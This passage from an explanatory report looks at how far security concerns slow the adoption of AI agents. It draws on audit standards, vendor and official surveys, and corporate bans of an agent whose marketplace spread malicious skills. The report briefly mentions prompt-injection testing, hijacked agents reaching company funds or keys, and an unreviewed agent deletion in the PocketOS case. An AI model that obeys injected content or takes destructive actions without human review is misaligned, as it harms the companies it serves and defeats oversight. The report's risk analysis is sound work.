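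A SOC 2 report contains a company's description of its system and controls, and an independent accountant's opinion on whether those controls meet criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. Security is the only compulsory subject. Processing integrity, which covers whether processing is complete, accurate and authorised, is optional, although it is closer to what a buyer of a payment agent wants to know.

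If a vendor's control is "we test every release for prompt injection", the auditor will check that the tests took place. The vendor could still pass the audit if its agent failed 20% of them, unless the control also set a maximum failure rate.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a company must show an auditor that it assesses the risks of its AI systems, assigns responsibility for them and keeps improving how it manages them. This makes it more likely that someone at the vendor has thought about prompt injection. But the certificate covers the management system, not the product, so attacks could succeed much more often against one certified vendor's agent than another's.

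An audit report may be out of date by the time a customer reads it, because the agent may have changed many times since the audit period ended. The audit also can't cover skills the customer adds later or permissions the customer sets too broadly. SOC 2 reports often list controls that customers have to operate themselves, and buyers of agents should read that part closely.

A buyer should first check that the report or certificate covers the agent product, since it may cover only the vendor's older services. The buyer can then ask for the results of adaptive injection tests on the current version and a sample log entry for a task like its own. If the entry doesn't show what the agent read, the buyer will have to record that information separately or accept that some incidents will remain unexplained.

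## How much security concerns slow adoption

Many companies run agents despite the weaknesses described so far. Security concerns can still lead a company to refuse a project, delay it, or go ahead but give the agent fewer powers. Employees may also deploy an agent without approval, in which case the concerns haven't slowed adoption. On the available evidence, security concerns limit what an agent may do more often than they stop a company from using one. The most quoted figures are a poor guide to how much adoption slows, because they come from companies that sell security products and they measure worry more than delay.

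### What security vendors found

The best-known figures come from Cisco's *Unpacking the State of AI Security in 2026* (2026), which reports that 83% of organisations planned to deploy agents and only 29% believed they were prepared to secure them. If both percentages describe the same organisations, at least 54% were planning to deploy agents they did not feel ready to secure. That is a worrying sign of risk but weak evidence that security concerns delay adoption, since feeling unprepared had not stopped these organisations from planning. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* adds that many deployments went ahead with limited readiness.

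Sources disagree about what another figure, 14.4%, measures. It comes from a February report by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents. According to Shadow AI Watch, it is the share of agents that went live with full approval from security and IT. Infonaligy's *Only 14% of AI Agent Deployments Have Full Security Approval* describes it as the share of teams with approval for their whole fleet of agents. The two shares can differ widely. If 100 companies each had ten agents and approved nine of them, 90% of the agents would have approval, but no company would have approved its whole fleet.

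Gravitee's figures on executives come from a separate December 2025 poll of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents in the US and UK. The report says 80.9% of technical teams were testing agents or running them in production. Infonaligy reports this as 81% of teams with agents in production, although the figure includes teams that were only testing them. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), another vendor's survey, found slower adoption. Of its 164 respondents, 46% had not started with agents, 40% were running pilots and only 14% had gone further.

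In a 2026 Darktrace survey published by Cloud Security Alliance, 92% of security professionals were concerned about the impact of agents. Darktrace sells software that detects attacks, and worrying about risks is part of a security professional's job. Concerned managers may still deploy agents on schedule.

Okta's *Survey* covers 150 IT and security decision-makers, whom the research company AlphaSights questioned in January 2026. Of these, 69% said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. Okta, which sells identity management, concludes that buyers are waiting for software suppliers to provide better controls before they put agents into production. But the answers don't show how long the typical delay was, and 86% of the same people called agent workflows very important or mission-critical.

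Companies that sponsor research on agent adoption often find that the main obstacle is one they can remove. Docker, whose software isolates programs from one another, concludes that security "sets the speed limit" for agents. Hale (2026), in *'The trust problem with agentic AI is really a data problem'*, covers a report linked to Boomi, which sells tools for connecting data. One Cisco study found a lack of security readiness, while Cisco's *The key to agentic AI adoption?* (2026), based on a survey of more than 3,400 IT and networking managers, identifies the network as the key. These findings may all be partly true, since a company tends to research the problems it knows. But a survey of security managers about security can't show how security compares as a barrier with cost or having no use for an agent.

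### What statistical offices found

Statistical offices don't sell security products, and their surveys usually ask about several obstacles at once. But most of these surveys cover all kinds of AI, of which agents are only a small part.

The strongest official evidence that security concerns slow adoption comes from Canada. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) is based on responses from 9,251 businesses, collected in April and early May. Cybersecurity or privacy was the most common barrier limiting their use of AI, at 13.4%, ahead of cost at 10.6%. The overall figure looks low partly because 40% of businesses said AI was not relevant to them, and such businesses would have no reason to review its security. The last column below excludes them, assuming that none of them also named security or privacy.

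| Employees | AI not relevant | Security or privacy limits AI use | Share among the remaining businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 41.4% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| 20–99 | 34.3% | 22.3% | 33.9% |
| 100 or more | 21.3% | 30.0% | 38.1% |
| All businesses | 40.0% | 13.4% | 22.3% |

On this reading, security or privacy limits AI use at more than a third of the larger companies that have a use for it. These companies do not necessarily use less AI than others. Information and cultural businesses were the most likely to report the barrier (30.9%) and also the most likely to use AI (42.3%). Companies probably encounter the problem as they deploy AI, so some that reported a limit will have restricted a project rather than abandoned it.

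Security is less prominent in the British figures. ONS, the UK's statistical office, received 38,637 survey responses in June 2026. Among businesses with ten or more employees, 41% reported no barriers to adopting AI in the previous three months. Those that reported barriers most often mentioned a lack of expertise, and cost was also common. The survey excludes finance and insurance, where a security failure could be especially expensive.

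*AI Adoption Research* (2026), published by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, is based on telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. The survey found that 32% faced significant barriers to implementing agents, compared with 18% for text generation, and that only 7% of AI users had adopted agents. Data security and accuracy were the most common challenges in deploying AI safely, yet most businesses said their concerns about trust had not prevented or delayed deployment. The interviews are more than eighteen months old, and agents have since gained far more ability to act.

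### Projects refused and products banned

Few businesses seem to reject AI outright because of security concerns. HRD's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook* reports a later Statistics Canada survey, from July and August 2026, in which 52.7% of businesses had no plans to use AI over the next year. Of those, 79.1% said AI was irrelevant to what they produce, and 10.8%, or about 5.7% of all businesses, cited privacy or security.

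Bans are better evidence than opinions that security concerns slow adoption, because a company that bans an agent gives up using it. According to OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun banned OpenClaw in early February 2026, as malicious skills were spreading through its marketplace.

It is unclear whether Meta banned OpenClaw across the company. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists Meta among the companies that banned the agent, but its summary is AI-generated. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report in which one Meta executive said he had told his team to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Wired also reported that Jason Grad, who runs a technology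 start-up, told his 20 employees to keep it off company hardware and away from work accounts.

These bans applied to one product that employees had begun installing themselves. They show that security concerns can lead companies to block a particular agent within days, but not that the same companies rejected agents in general. The research company Gartner advised businesses in December 2025 to block AI browsers for the time being, but that doesn't show how many did so.

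Insurance exclusions could become another reason for companies to reject agents. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The wording is optional and isn't specific to agents. A company can also still deploy an agent and carry the risk itself, so the existence of the wording alone doesn't show that any project stopped.

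Security teams are cautious about using AI in their own work. Only 25% had actively deployed it, according to research by the threat intelligence company Flashpoint (Palmer, 2026, *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*). In a Gallup survey, nearly half of workers who did not use AI had ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security (Jones, 2026, *Why your employees aren't using AI*). Because the survey figure combines these reasons, it can't be used to estimate the effect of security concerns alone.

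### Whether projects run late

Measuring delay requires comparing what companies planned with what they did. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, makes this comparison using the Census Bureau's business survey. According to TechInformed, over 20% of businesses in the last quarter of 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Federal Reserve researchers (2026) found a similar match for the first half of 2025. In 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by only 14%, though few of them had agents to secure then.

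This is the best evidence against a general delay, though it has gaps. If 20 companies in 100 planned to use AI, but five of them postponed and six others started unexpectedly, the total would be 21 and wouldn't show the postponements. Managers may also have allowed for a long security review when they gave their plans. And a company that starts using a chatbot on time counts as an adopter even if its payment agent is a year late.

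IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI between April and June 2026, and 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). That figure covers legal review, internal policy and other concerns besides security. In the same survey, 48% said agents could already start and complete tasks across workflows, and 40% said their organisation discussed the decision but delayed acting when performance data showed a possible improvement. This suggests that some of these companies would be slow even with a perfectly secure agent.

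### Agents with reduced powers

A company worried about an agent can keep using it but remove its most dangerous permissions. VentureBeat asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let some changes reach live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow this within a year. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share answering yes fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

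A 19-point drop in one month is suspiciously fast, and differences in who answered may explain some of it. The question also combines current practice with plans, so companies may have dropped plans without withdrawing any permissions. Plumb attributes the caution to doubts about how well companies can judge an agent's reliability, which depends on ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. These organisations were already using agents and kept investing in tools to evaluate them, so they seem to be restricting agents rather than moving away from them.

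Vendors' settings and government advice also restrict the use of agents without forbidding it. Anthropic left Claude Code's auto mode off by default for enterprise customers, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode disables some of ChatGPT's features for tighter control. The Five Eyes agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks.

Many organisations give AI autonomy before they are satisfied with their controls. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own. Some of the 87% who want better controls must therefore already let AI act independently.

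### Agents deployed without approval

Security reviews slow only the projects that go through them. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in the first quarter of 2026 and found that 11% felt completely prepared for the scale of agent deployment. In the same study, 70% said teams were deploying AI faster than IT could track, according to CIO Dive. Some of those teams may have had a manager's permission, but a security department can't review deployments it doesn't know about. Mills (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks*, cites Cloud Security Alliance research in which most organisations had discovered unknown agents in their systems.

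Government surveys also find workers using AI at companies that have not formally adopted it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analysed about 117,000 responses to the US Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 onwards. They found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. Only around 10% of the businesses contacted responded, so both estimates are somewhat uncertain.

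The ONS reports a wider gap in Britain, where 55% of employees use AI for work or education but only 35% of businesses report using it. Large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people, so the share of workers at AI-using firms is higher than the share of firms that use AI. The 20-point difference therefore does not measure unapproved use. In the US data, 18% of firms use AI, but the share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

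A ban or a slow review can therefore increase the risk it was meant to reduce, if employees turn to personal accounts instead.

### Growth and the other obstacles

Businesses have adopted AI quickly while security problems remained unsolved. The share of Canadian businesses using AI tripled in two years, from 6.1% to 19.2%, and the British share almost tripled from about 12% in late 2023. Mills cites Gartner's projection that 40% of business applications will contain agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. That figure counts agents that software makers build into their products, which customers may never switch on. Only 10% of the British businesses that use AI say they use it extensively.

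Security is one of several possible reasons for slow adoption. DSIT found that the most common factors preventing adoption were the lack of an identified need and limited skills. The CBI (2026), the British employers' organisation, working with the consultancy Oliver Wyman, lists an unclear business case, fragmented guidance, skills shortages, uncertain regulation, and concerns about data and suppliers as barriers. Over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals (Hale, 2026, *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*), a problem that better protection against prompt injection would not have solved.

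In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. On this view, even with a more capable model, a company using the invoice agent would still have to decide who answers for a wrong payment, rewrite its approval rules and retrain its clerks. The article announces a research organisation and sets out its outlook, so it offers a thesis to be tested and does not measure how much each obstacle slows adoption.

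Some security measures require a company to reorganise how it works, such as giving each agent its own identity, cutting back old permissions and recording purchase orders in a form that software can check. A manager filling in a survey could reasonably attribute a delay caused by this work to security, skills, cost or organisational change, so rankings of obstacles depend partly on which one managers choose.

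### Code assistance and unattended payments

How much security concerns slow adoption depends on the task. The table compares a coding agent that proposes changes to a company's internal software with an invoice agent that pays suppliers without human supervision.

| | Internal code assistance | Unattended payments |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | Mostly the company's own code, with some outside packages and web pages | Invoices from outsiders |
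| Check before the action takes effect | A developer's review and automated tests | Software rules only |
| Undoing a mistake | Restore the previous version | Ask the bank to recall the money |
| What a hijacked agent can reach | Source code and any keys on the machine | Company funds |

Adoption figures fit this difference, though they are patchy. Among US firms that use AI, 41% use it in IT, according to Bonney and colleagues. Brookings cites a late 2024 KPMG survey in which 71% of 2,900 companies used AI in corporate finance to some degree. But in a 2025 Deloitte poll of finance and accounting professionals, only 13.5% worked at firms that used agents. The two polls covered different groups, and agents were newer then, so security explains only some of the gap. Neither poll reports payments separately, and they are probably among the last finance tasks that companies would hand over.

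Coding agents face a similar barrier once they can change live systems. A developer can discard a bad proposal before it does harm, but nobody had the chance to reject the PocketOS deletion. VentureBeat's question about changes without human review is therefore a better guide to security than the number of companies with coding assistants.

Companies also gain less from removing the last human check on payments. Suppose a clerk costs €30 an hour and spends five minutes on each of 40 invoices a day. Over 250 working days, that comes to €25,000. If the agent prepares each payment and the clerk takes one minute to approve it, the company saves €20,000. Letting the agent pay unattended would save the other €5,000, but one false payment of €4,800 would cancel nearly all of that extra saving.

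A company gains much more by dropping code review than by dropping invoice approval, because understanding an unfamiliar change can take a developer almost as long as writing it. For invoices, paying matched orders automatically, as described earlier, is a cheaper compromise. The clerk would have only four invoices left to approve each day, which would cost about €500 a year in the clerk's time.
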